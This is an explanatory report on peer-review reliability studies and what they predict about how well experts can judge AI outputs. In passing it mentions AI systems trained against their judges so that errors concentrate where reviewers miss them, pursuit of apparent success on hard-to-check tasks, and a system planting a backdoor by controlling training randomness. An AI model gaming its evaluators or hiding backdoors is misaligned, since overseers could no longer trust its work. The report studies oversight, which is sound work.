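# What studies of peer review predict about expert judgment of AI outputs

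## How reviewer reliability is measured, and why it bears on AI oversight

A company asks an immunologist whether a twenty-page clinical trial design written by an AI system is good enough to approve. The immunologist knows the field but has one afternoon to review the design and no answer key to check it against. A second immunologist with the same amount of time might reject a design that the first approved, and the only way to settle the disagreement would be to run the trial.

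Journals, funding agencies and scientific conferences have put specialists in much the same position for decades. In peer review, an editor or committee sends a paper or grant application to other experts in the field, called referees or reviewers, and relies on their opinions when deciding whether to publish or fund it. Researchers have long studied how well this works. In *A Reliability-Generalization Study of Journal Peer Reviews*, Bornmann, Mutz and Daniel (2010) found 84 studies of agreement between journal referees from 1966 to 2008. Comparable studies of experts judging AI outputs are recent and few, so the older literature offers a starting estimate of how far to trust the immunologist.

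### What expert oversight is for

Expert oversight is the checking of an AI system's outputs by people trained in the subject. Developers use it partly to train the system. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developer trains the AI system towards answers the second model scores highly. If the judges consistently prefer a certain kind of wrong answer, the system learns to give it. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) point out in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, a study of psychiatrists who rated chatbot replies, that about a thousand well-chosen examples can be enough to adapt a model to a specialist field, so a few experts can have a large effect.

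Experts also supply the standard for measuring an AI system. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Nobody knows by other means which proposal is better, so the test counts the one an experienced researcher preferred as correct. Experts also approve finished work, such as a proof, a treatment plan or a report on whether the next model is safe to release, and somebody then acts on their verdict.

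Scalable oversight covers methods meant to let people supervise AI systems on tasks people could not judge well unaided. Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, uses the term for ways AI can amplify human evaluation, for instance by splitting a long assessment into small parts and helping with each. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) uses it more broadly, for research on getting models smarter than people to do what people intend (aligning them). Debate, in which two AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, is also a scalable oversight method.

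These methods still depend on human judgment. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) observe that current proposals assume one person can judge each small part clearly and correctly. They argue that when the research question is hard, experts will still disagree about some of the parts. Experts' reliability on such disputed questions therefore matters even if no one plans to ask them for an unaided verdict on the whole.

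### Reliability and validity

Reliability is how closely independent judges of the same item agree, and validity is how closely their verdicts match the truth or the item's real quality.

Suppose two mathematicians referee ten AI-written proofs, six correct and four with a gap, and both judge mainly by how fully the text spells out each step. The four flawed proofs happen to be long and fluent, so both referees pass them, along with three of the correct ones. Both reject the other three correct proofs because they are terse. The referees agree on all ten proofs but judge only three of them correctly.

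The problem in this example is bias, an error in a consistent direction that the judges share. Noise is error with no consistent direction, such as when one referee is tired and the other is not. A study can detect noise by giving the same item to two people, because noise makes them agree less. Shared bias makes them agree more, so a study can detect it only by comparing their judgments with the truth.

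Noise limits how valid a rating can be. If a rating consists of real quality plus random error, its correlation with real quality is the square root of its reliability. Bornmann and colleagues report an average reliability of 0.34 for journal referees, which would give a correlation of 0.58.

Disagreement between reviewers does not necessarily mean that one of them has made an error. Bornmann and colleagues cite Liv Langfeldt's argument that low agreement on a panel may show that the panel covers a wide range of views about good research. An editor who pairs a generalist with a specialist should expect them to differ, and may make a better decision as a result. It is also a mistake to treat a referee's score as the truth. *Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (2026) describes the score as the product of a social process in which reviewers have little time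 and rely on rules of thumb.

### Kappa, the ICC and alpha

The simplest measure is percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It misleads when most items get the same verdict. Suppose two experts check the same 100 answers and each rejects 5, with no overlap. Their percent agreement is 90%, even though they disagree about every answer that either of them rejected.

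Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would give:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 0 when agreement is at chance level and 1 when it is perfect. In the example, chance agreement is 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.905) / 0.095, or about −0.05. The same arithmetic applies to finding errors. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a test of automated reviewers on papers with planted mistakes, two systems catch 80% and 91% of one type of error. By chance, they would both catch or both miss about 75% of those errors.

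Kappa can also be low when raters usually agree. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), scientists rated individual criticisms taken from reviews of published papers. On criticisms by human reviewers, the raters agreed 84.7% of the time in one comparison (kappa 0.12) and 83.9% of the time in another (kappa 0.06). Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that estimates chance agreement differently, was 0.81. The raters gave most criticisms the same label, but when one rater gave an unusual label, that barely helped predict the other's. For oversight, the low figure is usually the relevant one, since the purpose of checking is to catch the rare bad output.

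For scores on a scale, researchers mostly use the intraclass correlation, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from real differences between the items:

ICC = variance between items / (variance between items + error variance)

The intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) is high when judges give the same item nearly the same score and different items clearly different scores. Ordinary correlation doesn't fall when one judge scores every item higher by the same amount. If one referee gives four papers 1, 2, 3 and 4 points and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is a perfect 1, but the ICC in its simplest form is 0.74 because a paper's score depends partly on who read it. Jafari and colleagues cite 0.40 as the usual minimum for an acceptable ICC.

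Krippendorff's alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of judges and with missing data. It is negative when judges disagree more than they would by chance, as the psychiatrists in Jafari and colleagues' study did on one criterion (−0.203).

### What averaging several judges can repair

Editors ask two or three referees because noise partly cancels when independent judgments are averaged. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of k judges, where r is the reliability of one:

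R = kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

If the total variance of a single rating is 1, then r of it reflects the item and 1 − r is error. Averaging k ratings leaves the item variance unchanged and divides the error variance by k. The reliability of the average is therefore r / (r + (1 − r)/k), which rearranges to the formula.

With r = 0.34, the combined ratings of two judges have a reliability of 0.51, and those of three have a reliability of 1.02 / 1.68, or about 0.61. Reaching 0.8 takes about eight judges, and reaching 0.9 takes about eighteen. Few journals could find eight referees for a paper, and a company that wants labels on thousands of specialist answers would find it at least as hard to get eight judges for each one.

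Choosing better judges can also raise reliability, as an alternative to adding more. Bornmann and colleagues describe a trial by Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond in which a few selected experts each read every grant proposal in their own subfield. With 4.3 readers per proposal on average, their ratings of the applicants reached a reliability of 0.88. Working backwards with the formula gives about 0.63 for a single reader. The same number of ordinary referees, each with a reliability of 0.34, would have reached 0.69. By this reckoning, going from one ordinary referee to 4.3 adds 0.35 to reliability, and choosing better readers who each read more proposals adds a further 0.19.

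All of this assumes that the judges' errors are independent. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) credits peer review's success partly to the averaging of "diverse and independent judgements", and Bowkis and colleagues list human reviewers' shared biases as one thing that could make a body of AI-written research look safer than it is. Suppose that, of the 0.34 of score variation that referees have in common, 0.20 reflects real quality and 0.14 reflects a shared preference for confident prose. Eight referees would still reach a reliability of 0.8 by the formula, but only about 47% of the variation in their average score would track quality, and a study of their agreement would not detect the problem. Adding referees would make the average more repeatable but would not remove this bias.

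### From referees to AI outputs

These results may apply to AI oversight because the tasks are similar. Referees and overseers both read long technical work in far less time than a person would need to produce it, and neither has an answer key. Both are also scarce. Kim and colleagues note that the number of qualified reviewers is not growing as fast as scientific output.

Leike (2022) makes the most explicit published use of the parallel between peer review and AI oversight, in *Why I'm optimistic about our alignment approach*. Leike, then at OpenAI, wanted AI systems to do alignment research and people to evaluate it, a plan that depends on evaluation being easier than research. Part of the evidence came from NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference that has twice sent about a tenth of its submissions to two separate committees. Leike estimated that a paper takes at least 1,000 hours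 to write and about 12 to review, yet the committees agreed 77% of the time on acceptance and 94% of the time on the top-rated papers. Leike called this "an incredibly high agreement rate", well above the 70–80% among OpenAI's data labellers.

Those are raw percentages, uncorrected for chance agreement. *The NeurIPS 2021 Consistency Experiment*, the organisers' account by Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), reports that the committees disagreed on 23.0% of 882 papers. Random decisions at the same acceptance rate would have produced disagreement on 35.1%, so kappa is 1 − 23.0/35.1, or about 0.34. The 94% probably refers to the papers picked for talks. One committee would have picked 29 and the other 25, with 3 in common, so they gave the same verdict on 834 papers. Random picks would have matched on about 830.

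Correcting for chance also reverses the comparison with labellers. If a labeller chooses between two answers that are about equally likely to win, chance agreement is 50%, so 75% agreement gives a kappa of 0.5. Leike's more modest point still holds, because the committees agreed more often than chance would predict with roughly a hundredth of the authors' effort, so their reviews held some signal. But the agreement was not high, and it is evidence only of reliability.

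Carlsmith argues from the historical record instead of from agreement statistics. Carlsmith holds that people have judged work in the natural sciences and mathematics fairly well, because experiments and formal methods settle disputes, but have judged philosophy, forecasting and other conceptual work poorly, and expects the same difference in evaluations of AI-written research. Bowkis and colleagues compare the human role in a later stage of automated research to that of a funding body assessing the results of a grant, and expect errors to be harder to find than in human work. Jafari and colleagues argue that because clinicians often disagree about diagnoses even with the patient in front of them, nobody should expect much agreement about an isolated piece of AI text.

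Peer review and AI oversight differ in ways that could make expert judgment of AI outputs either more or less reliable than peer review. The most important difference is probably that AI systems can be trained against the judge.

RLHF adjusts an AI system thousands of times towards a reviewer's approval, whereas a human author only learns something of referees' tastes over a career. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that the errors left in AI-written research will concentrate among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* attributes current systems' pursuit of apparent success mainly to how training grades hard-to-check tasks. Leike conceded that a malicious system could plant a backdoor in a model just by controlling the randomness during training, and a reviewer who did not know the trick would miss it.

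AI mistakes may also be unfamiliar. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a research agent that tests whether a model is secretly pursuing its own goals and names the file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test to the model. Few human researchers would do that, so few reviewers would look for it. According to *Managing Verification Debt* (2026), AI systems can produce manuscripts at machine speed, while expert time still limits their evaluation. Many outputs from one model can also share the same flaw.

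Machine checking helps the overseer because a program can run code or verify a proof written in a formal language, which leaves the expert to check whether the formal statement captures the intended theorem. *A Vision for the Future of an AI-Integrated Research Ecosystem* (2026) asks whether a single human expert could judge significance if machines handled verification. The Spearman-Brown figures are a reason for caution. If judgments of significance are about as reliable as referees' overall ratings, going from three judges to one lowers reliability from 0.61 to 0.34.

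Many overseers also answer a narrower question than referees do, such as whether a proof is correct. Referees judge importance and fit, on which competent people can differ without either being mistaken. When Beygelzimer and colleagues surveyed the committee chairs about papers that had split the NeurIPS committees, 48% of responses described a borderline paper with no real disagreement.

Leike, Carlsmith, and Bowkis and colleagues have argued in general terms from the evaluation of human research to the evaluation of AI outputs, but the specific forecasts here are this report's own inferences. Experts who judge the value of AI-written work will probably agree with each other about as little as referees do, while experts who check its correctness will probably agree more often. If a system was trained on its judges' approval, those judges will probably miss more of its errors than referees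 miss in human work.

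## How often referees of the same work agree

### Journal referees

The average reliability of 0.34 for a single journal referee comes from studies that differ a good deal. Bornmann and colleagues found 84 studies, 48 of which reported enough detail to combine. These 48 covered 19,443 manuscripts and supplied 70 reliability coefficients. The 44 intraclass and ordinary correlations averaged 0.34, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.29 to 0.39. The 26 values of Cohen's kappa averaged 0.17 (0.13 to 0.21).

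If two referees each recommend half of the papers they read, they will agree on 50% by chance alone, and a kappa of 0.17 means they agree on 58.5%. This average kappa is roughly consistent with the average ICC of 0.34, despite being half as large, because a yes-or-no verdict discards the difference between a strong paper and a passable one. If two referees' underlying opinions follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.34, and each recommends the half they rate higher, their verdicts will have a kappa of about 0.22.

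The 0.34 estimate may be too high. It comes from a random-effects model, which assumes that true reliability varies between studies and so gives small studies relatively more weight. A fixed-effects model, which assumes one true value and weights each study by its precision, gives 0.23. This estimate is lower because larger studies found less agreement. Bornmann and colleagues estimated that reliability falls from 0.40 in a study of 100 manuscripts to 0.34 in a study of 500, and sample size alone accounted for 47% of the variation between studies. They attributed this to publication bias, since journals will publish a small study if its result is striking but publish disappointing results only from large samples. They concluded that readers should give less credence to studies reporting high agreement.

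The field of research had no detectable effect on agreement. Referees in the natural sciences agreed no more than those in the social sciences, which fits the sociologist Stephen Cole's view that every discipline lacks consensus at its research frontier. Hiding authors' names had no detectable effect either, but only three of the 44 coefficients came from journals known to hide them, too few to show whether it makes a difference.

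### Grant reviewers, and how alike the proposals are

Grant reviewers judge a plan before anyone has carried it out, so their task is closer to that of the immunologist with the AI-written trial design. In the best-known study, *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, Pier, Brauer and colleagues (2018) copied the review process of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. They had 43 experienced reviewers rate 25 real applications and estimated an ICC of zero, with a confidence interval reaching up to 0.14. They wrote that the outcome seemed to depend more on the reviewer than on the research proposed. According to Hamilton (2018), in *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*, each of these reviewers was internally consistent, but they differed in how they turned a given number of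 weaknesses into a score.

A larger study found nearly as little agreement. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019), in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?*, used ratings of 48 applications by 412 scientists, about 26 ratings for each application. They estimated that the average of three reviewers' ratings has a reliability of 0.2 and that reaching 0.5 would take twelve reviewers, which implies a reliability of about 0.08 for one reviewer. Reviewers agreed least about a project's significance, for which reaching 0.5 would take 17 to 21 reviewers. They agreed most about the applicant, for which three reviewers reached about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspected that reviewers were counting past grants and publications, which anyone can do consistently whether or not the count is a good guide to the proposal's quality.

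Both studies used applications that the NIH eventually funded, some at the first attempt and some after revision. This matters because the ICC falls towards zero when items are nearly equal in quality, even if the reviewers judge them as well as they would a more varied set.

Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, tested how much this range restriction matters. They used ratings from the full range of submissions, covering 2,076 applications to the NIH and 72 to a program reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences (AIBS). A single reviewer's rating had a reliability of 0.34 in the NIH data and 0.37 in the AIBS data. Averaging three ratings raised reliability to 0.61 and 0.64, which a common rule of thumb classes as good. They then discarded the lowest-scoring applications and estimated reliability again. When they kept less than about the top 70%,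 the estimate was zero or close to it in both datasets. They also showed that with only two or three ratings per application, the usual statistical method can estimate reliability as exactly zero when it is actually positive.

Their test probably exaggerates the effect of range restriction. They picked the top applications by averaging the same scores whose agreement they then measured, which removes differences due to luck along with real ones. In Pier and colleagues' study, the NIH had selected the applications using its own earlier reviews. Suppose quality is normally distributed, one reviewer's reliability is 0.34 over the full range, and an independent panel of three picks the top 18%. About half of the real variation in quality would remain, and one reviewer's reliability among the chosen applications would be about 0.21. So range restriction explains much of the gap between 0.34 and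 zero, but perhaps not all of it. Pier and colleagues had only 83 ratings, so their exact figure deserves little weight.

The restricted figure is sometimes the right one for overseeing AI. When a company asks experts to choose between several answers from the same strong model, the answers are similar in quality, and the company needs to know how reliable the experts are on those answers.

The newest large study, *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026), covers whole pools of applicants. It collected 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders and analysed 89,284 of them. The reliability of a single reviewer ranged from 0.18 to 0.29 depending on the funder, and reaching a reliability of 0.75 would take 8 to 14 reviewers. Earlier work on ordinary pools gives similar numbers. *Heterogeneity of Inter-Rater Reliabilities of Grant Peer Reviews and Its Determinants*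 (Mutz, Bornmann and Daniel, 2012) found a single-reviewer reliability of 0.26 for 8,329 proposals to the Austrian Science Fund. *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?* (Guthrie, Ghiga and Wooding, 2017) cites values of 0.19 to 0.23.

Hand-picked specialists' scores were about 15% further apart than those of general panel members, although Hesselberg and colleagues had predicted that the specialists would agree more. Specialists may notice more issues on which informed people differ, or funders may send them the hardest applications; the data don't show which. Disagreement was about 6% lower among reviewers who had a duty to study the application in depth. If that carries over to AI outputs, paying for more of an expert's time may improve agreement more than finding a more specialized expert, though both effects are small.

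By contrast, Pina, Hren and Marušić (2015), in *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, judged agreement to be high across 24,897 proposals to a European Union fellowship scheme, since reviewers typically deviated from a proposal's average by 5.4 points on a scale of 0 to 100. But a small deviation in points does not imply a high ICC. Of the four Norwegian funders, the Foundation Dam had the smallest deviations and also the lowest ICC, because its reviewers gave nearly every application a similar score. Two experts who give every AI answer 80 or 85 will also seem to agree, but their scores will do little to distinguish good answers from bad.

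### What panel discussion does

Grant reviewers usually score applications on their own and then meet to discuss them. *'Your comments are meaner than your score'* (Pier, Raclaw and colleagues, 2017), an earlier paper drawing on the same simulated NIH reviews, tested whether meeting reduces their disagreement. Four panels reviewed applications from one pool of 25 cancer research proposals. In each panel, three assigned reviewers read an application closely and gave it a preliminary score. The panel discussed only the half with the best preliminary scores, for about 15 minutes each. The assigned reviewers then announced final scores, and the other members added theirs.

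The table gives Krippendorff's alpha at each stage, averaged over the four panels in the middle column.

| Stage | Agreement within a panel | Agreement between panels |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned reviewers, before discussion | 0.09 | 0.23 |
| Assigned reviewers, after discussion | 0.55 | 0.10 |
| Whole panel, after discussion | 0.67 | −0.05 |

After discussion, members of the same panel agreed more with one another, but agreement between panels fell. Some of that fall may again be due to range restriction, since only the better half of the applications got a final score. But the same pattern appeared on the twelve applications that at least two panels discussed. The average gap between the highest and lowest panel scores grew from 0.7 to 1.3 points on the nine-point scale, just short of conventional statistical significance.

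The four panels gave one application, which the researchers gave the pseudonym Abel, average preliminary scores between 2.0 and 3.7, where 1 is best. After discussion, one panel scored it 2, another about 3 and another 5. The fourth panel had ranked it too low to discuss.

The videotapes suggest how this happens. In one meeting, three reviewers had agreed to give an application a 4 when the chair said that the concerns were serious and that 4 was "a very high score". All three changed to a 5. Another panel gave the same application a 3. Pier and colleagues counted 71 such exchanges about what a score should mean, and each panel developed its own interpretation.

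Pier and colleagues also cite a Finnish experiment by Fogelholm and others, in which two panels rated the same 65 applications. Discussion did not make the ratings more reliable. It may also change less than reviewers expect. Some studies cited in *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* estimate that discussion moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

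Anyone collecting expert ratings of AI outputs should record each expert's rating before the experts talk. Experts may agree after a meeting because one of them pointed out a flaw the others missed, or because they followed whoever spoke first, and the agreement figure alone is not enough to tell which.

### How much of a rating belongs to the judge

An ICC combines all variation that doesn't come from differences between items. Some of that variation may come from judges who are consistently harsh or lenient, and some from judges who value different things. Ward, Jones and Bornmann (2026), in *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment*, tried to separate these sources with an unusually large dataset of 239,521 ratings by 12,649 judges of 193,128 papers on H1 Connect. On this platform, invited biomedical experts recommend published papers as "good", "very good"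 or "exceptional".

Their simplest model treats each rating as the sum of an overall average, a paper effect (how highly judges tend to rate that paper), a judge effect (how harshly or generously that judge tends to rate) and a remainder. Judge effects accounted for 26% of the variance in ratings and paper effects for 18%, leaving 56% unexplained. When the model also included a journal effect, the papers' share fell to 10%, while journals accounted for 5% and judges for 25%.

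The fullest model used the labels that judges attach to papers, such as "new finding", "controversial" or "good for teaching". Ward and colleagues reduced these labels to six factors and let each judge respond differently to each factor, since one judge might reward novelty more than another. These individual responses accounted for 49.5% of the variance. Severity accounted for another 11.5% in this model, which brought the judges' total to 61%. Papers and journals together accounted for 7%.

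A weakness of the dataset is its average of only 1.24 ratings per paper, which means at least three-quarters of the papers have a single rating. When a paper's only judge calls it exceptional, the model can separate the paper's quality from the judge's generosity only by using the judge's other ratings. Those are poor evidence too, because H1 Connect judges choose which papers to recommend. A judge who writes only about landmark papers will look lenient, so some of what the model counts as severity may be real quality in the papers that judge picked. Ward and colleagues repeated the analysis on about 76,000 ratings of papers with at least two judges, each of whom had rated at least two papers. The split stayed much the same, except that severity's share was smaller.

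The figure of 61% has further problems. The judges assigned the labels themselves, so a link between label and rating may relate two parts of one judge's opinion rather than the opinion and a feature of the paper. When Ward and colleagues shuffled the labels at random, the 49.5% fell to 0.6%. The drop shows that labels and ratings are linked, but not that the labels describe the papers. Ward and colleagues also report that the whole model explains 42% of the variance in ratings by a standard measure, which is hard to reconcile with shares of 61% and 7% for its parts.

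Comparing 26% with 18% requires fewer assumptions. The 18% means a reliability of 0.18 for one judge, which is at the bottom of the Norwegian range. It comes from a pool in which the lowest available rating is "good". Ward and colleagues found that gender and national affiliation explained under 1% of the variance, so most of the variation was specific to individual judges.

Severity is easier to correct than taste. If one expert scores every AI answer a point lower than the others do, a company can add the point back. But the Norwegian data suggest that this would do little to reduce disagreement. Hesselberg and colleagues calculated that removing every reviewer's general leniency or strictness would reduce it by about 1.5%. Most of the disagreement was specific to particular pairings of reviewer and application.

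### Two committees, the same papers

The NeurIPS experiments measure what authors care about most, which is whether a different committee would have made a different decision. Cortes and Lawrence (2021), in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, look back on the 2014 experiment, which they ran as the conference's program chairs. They split the reviewers at random into two committees, which both reached a decision on 166 papers:

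| | Committee 1 accepts | Committee 1 rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Committee 2 accepts | 22 | 22 |
| Committee 2 rejects | 21 | 101 |

The committees agreed on 123 papers, or 74.1%, and split on 43. Committee 1 accepted 43 of the 166 and Committee 2 accepted 44. If they had chosen independently at those rates, both would have accepted 6.9% of the papers and both would have rejected 54.5%, for a chance agreement of 61.3%. Kappa is therefore

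κ = (0.741 − 0.613) / (1 − 0.613) ≈ 0.33

Each committee accepted only about half of the papers that the other accepted.

Cortes and Lawrence also modelled each score as the sum of three parts: the paper's quality as all reviewers see it, the reviewer's general severity, and the reviewer's own opinion of the paper. The variances of these parts were 1.28, 0.24 and 1.27. Severity therefore accounted for about 9% of the total variance, a much smaller share than on H1 Connect, perhaps because the conference assigns papers instead of letting reviewers choose them. The remaining variance was split about equally between shared and personal opinion.

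That implies a single-reviewer reliability of about 0.5, which is high for this literature and probably too high. At that reliability, the average scores of two independent committees of three should correlate at about 0.75. The actual correlation was 0.55, which implies a reliability of about 0.29 for one reviewer. Cortes and Lawrence's own simulation also overestimated agreement. It predicted that the committees would share 63% of accepted papers, but they shared only half, although the sample was small enough for chance to explain the gap. One possible reason for the overestimates is that the model was fitted to scores from reviewers who served on the same committee and could discuss the papers. Some of what it attributes to a paper's quality may be a view that the committee's members came to share through discussion, as happened on the NIH panels.

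*Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary as the Field Has Grown?* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) gives the full results of the larger 2021 experiment. Submissions had grown more than fivefold since 2014, and the program needed over 8,000 reviewers, but the consistency of decisions had barely changed. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other would have rejected 50.6%. A rejected paper had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other committee.

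The 882 papers in the experiment include 118 that authors withdrew after seeing their reviews, all of which count as agreement. Leaving them out raises disagreement from 23.0% to 26.6% and lowers kappa from 0.34 to 0.31. Many of the splits were close, and disagreement falls to 16.0% if a paper that one committee rejected and the other marked as a borderline acceptance counts as agreement. But on 24 papers, every member of one committee wanted to accept and every member of the other wanted to reject.

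Beygelzimer and colleagues also recorded the 2021 scores before any discussion, so the data measure how well reviewers agree independently. The two committees' average initial scores correlated at 0.575. With three reviewers per paper on each committee, that implies a correlation of about 0.31 between two individual reviewers, close to the figure for journals.

### Why a stricter cut is more arbitrary

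The 2021 results suggest that committees agree less about which papers are best than about which are good enough to accept. If the conference had accepted only the papers chosen for talks, about 3% of submissions, one committee would have rejected 88.8% of the papers the other accepted. The figure would have been 63.2% if the conference had dropped only the borderline acceptances, and 42.7% if it had kept those and added the borderline rejections.

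Most of this follows from the arithmetic of noisy scores. A paper gets above a very high bar by being good and by drawing reviewers who happen to like it more than most would. The higher the bar, the fewer papers can clear it on quality alone, and the more the winners depend on a lucky draw that a second committee will not repeat. Suppose that two committees' average scores follow a normal distribution and correlate at 0.58, as they did in 2021. The overlap between their lists then depends on the share they accept:

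| Share accepted | Accepted papers that the other committee would also accept |
|---|---|
| 50% | 70% |
| 23% | 50% |
| 10% | 37% |
| 3% | 25% |

The model correctly predicts 50% at the conference's actual acceptance rate. At a rate of 3%, the committees had only 3 of about 27 papers in common, even fewer than the model predicts. Some of the shortfall could be chance, given so few papers, but Beygelzimer and colleagues note that the organisers also chose talks for their appeal to a broad audience, which is more subjective than a score.

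*Assessing quality of selection procedures* (2022) shows how to calculate a selection's error rates from the reliability of the ratings and the share selected. These rates are a minimum, because ratings that partly measure the wrong thing will produce more errors. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of grant reviewers agreed on the funding decision for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones.

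Experts overseeing an AI may be asked to pick out the best tenth of its answers or to screen out the worst tenth. On this simple model, two panels' lists would overlap just as poorly in either case, because the cuts are equally extreme. Real reviewers may agree somewhat more about the worst answers, if the flaws in bad work are easier to see.

For the 2014 retrospective, Cortes and Lawrence checked each paper's citations seven years later. Among 414 accepted papers, reviewers' scores had no significant correlation with citations (0.05, with a standard error of 0.05). Among the 680 rejected papers they traced, most of which had to find another outlet, higher-scoring papers did receive more citations. They concluded that the review process was good at identifying poor papers but bad at identifying good ones.

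That conclusion needs the same caution as the NIH results. Accepted papers cover only a narrow range of the submissions, and restricting the range lowers the correlation between scores and citations just as it lowers agreement between reviewers. Citations are also a rough measure of merit, as Cortes and Lawrence acknowledge. Still, the scores were almost useless for predicting which accepted papers would become influential.

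### Whether disagreement is a fault

Langfeldt's argument suggests that reviewers with different expertise may disagree and still be useful to an editor. Bornmann and colleagues also quote the statistician John Bailar, who held that too much agreement is a sign that the reviewers were "not properly selected for diversity". Cortes and Lawrence add that it may be better for a committee's mistakes to vary, since a consistent error would shut out the same kind of paper every time.

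This is a good defence of disagreement within a panel, but a weaker one of disagreement between panels. If reviewers' strengths complement one another and each panel has a similar mix of them, two panels should reach similar decisions. The NeurIPS organisers divided their reviewers at random, so the committees had much the same mix on average, yet they shared only half of their accepted papers. Either the discussions failed to combine what the reviewers knew, or three or four people are too few to represent the range of expert opinion.

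Knowing that the disagreement was legitimate doesn't help the author either. Hill, in *peer review agreement*, quotes the philosopher Carole Lee, one of the researchers behind the range-restriction study, as saying that low agreement can make the outcome an arbitrary result of which perspectives the reviewers bring. Hill suggests letting reviewers talk through their differences before anyone reduces them to a number. The NIH panels did talk, although they had already given scores, and each panel reached a different answer.

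The objection has even less force for a company with one expert, because a lone reviewer has nobody to complement. If the immunologist approves a trial design because immunologists of that school tend to like such designs, the company won't hear another school's reasonable objection. The company could reduce this problem by asking narrower questions, such as separate ones about safety and novelty, which experts may weigh differently. Hesselberg and colleagues recommend clearer criteria and more structured forms for the same reason, but they expect only modest gains.

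### A prediction for ratings of AI outputs

The table collects the estimates for overall ratings. Where a source gives only one reviewer's reliability, the last column applies the Spearman-Brown formula.

| Source | What the reviewers rated | One reviewer | Average of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erosheva and colleagues | Grant applications, full range | 0.34–0.37 | 0.61–0.64 |
| Bornmann and colleagues | Journal manuscripts | 0.34 | 0.61 |
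| Beygelzimer and colleagues | Conference papers | 0.31 | 0.58 |
| Mutz and colleagues | Austrian grant applications | 0.26 | 0.51 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | Norwegian grant applications | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 |
| Ward and colleagues | Papers already picked for recommendation | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Forscher and colleagues | Applications the NIH eventually funded | 0.08 | 0.20 |

The reviewers in these studies were not rating AI outputs, so the estimates here are extrapolations. If one qualified expert rates the overall quality of a varied set of AI outputs, the best guess for the reliability of those ratings is about 0.3, with a plausible range of 0.2 to 0.4. Averaging the ratings of three experts who work independently should raise the reliability to about 0.56, with a range of 0.43 to 0.67. If the outputs are all of similar quality, as when one strong model answers the same question several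 times, reliability should drop to 0.1 to 0.2 for one expert and 0.25 to 0.43 for the average of three.

Suppose each expert approves a quarter of the outputs. If opinions are normally distributed with a reliability of 0.3, two experts would agree on about 69% of the outputs, for a kappa of about 0.17, and each would approve about 38% of the outputs the other approved. Two separate panels of three would agree on about 76%, with a kappa of 0.35, and each would approve about half of the outputs the other approved.

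*Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* (2026) points out that low agreement among human reviewers limits how closely an outside system can agree with them. At a reliability of 0.3, even an automated judge that gave each output its expected rating across all experts would correlate at only about 0.55 with a single expert's scores.

The prediction would be wrong if single experts rating a varied set of AI outputs had a reliability above 0.5 or close to zero.

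## How many planted errors referees find

Editors at medical journals measured directly how many mistakes referees miss, because agreement rates cannot show this. They put known errors into a manuscript, sent it out for review and counted how many each referee reported.

### Three experiments at medical journals

Baxt, Waeckerle and colleagues (1998), in *Who Reviews the Reviewers?*, invented a paper about a placebo-controlled trial of propranolol for migraine and planted 10 major and 13 minor errors in it. The *Annals of Emergency Medicine* sent the paper to all 262 of its reviewers, and 203 returned a review. On average they found about 34% of the major errors, and 68% of the reviewers did not notice that the paper's results failed to support its conclusions.

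Of the 199 referees who made a recommendation, 117 wanted to reject the paper, 67 wanted a revision and 15 wanted to accept it. Those who wanted to reject it had found 39% of the major errors, those who wanted a revision 30%, and those who wanted to accept it 17%. So 41% of these referees did not recommend rejecting a paper with ten major errors.

Godlee, Gale and Martyn (1998) introduced eight weaknesses into a paper that a journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 reviewers, and the 221 who replied commented on an average of two weaknesses. According to HowStuffWorks, nobody found more than five, and 16% found none.

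Schroter, Black and colleagues ran the largest experiment, at the *BMJ*, and reported it in *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (2004). They put nine major and five minor errors into each of three published reports of randomized trials. About 600 reviewers agreed to take part, and between 418 and 522 of them reviewed each paper, according to *Keep calm and carry on*. Their later analysis, *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008), reports that reviewers found an average of 2.58, 2.71 and 3.0 of the nine major errors in the three papers, or 29% to 33%.

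The *BMJ* referees most often caught biased randomization, a flaw in how a trial assigns people to treatments. More than 60% of those who rejected a paper reported it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who didn't reject it. The referees were particularly likely to miss errors about the study's context. One plausible reason is that courses on clinical trials teach reviewers to check the randomization, while noticing errors about context takes knowledge from outside the paper.

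Referees should have recommended rejecting all three papers. On the first paper, 30% of the referees who went on to review another and 42% of those who dropped out did not recommend rejection.

### Training, blinding and signing

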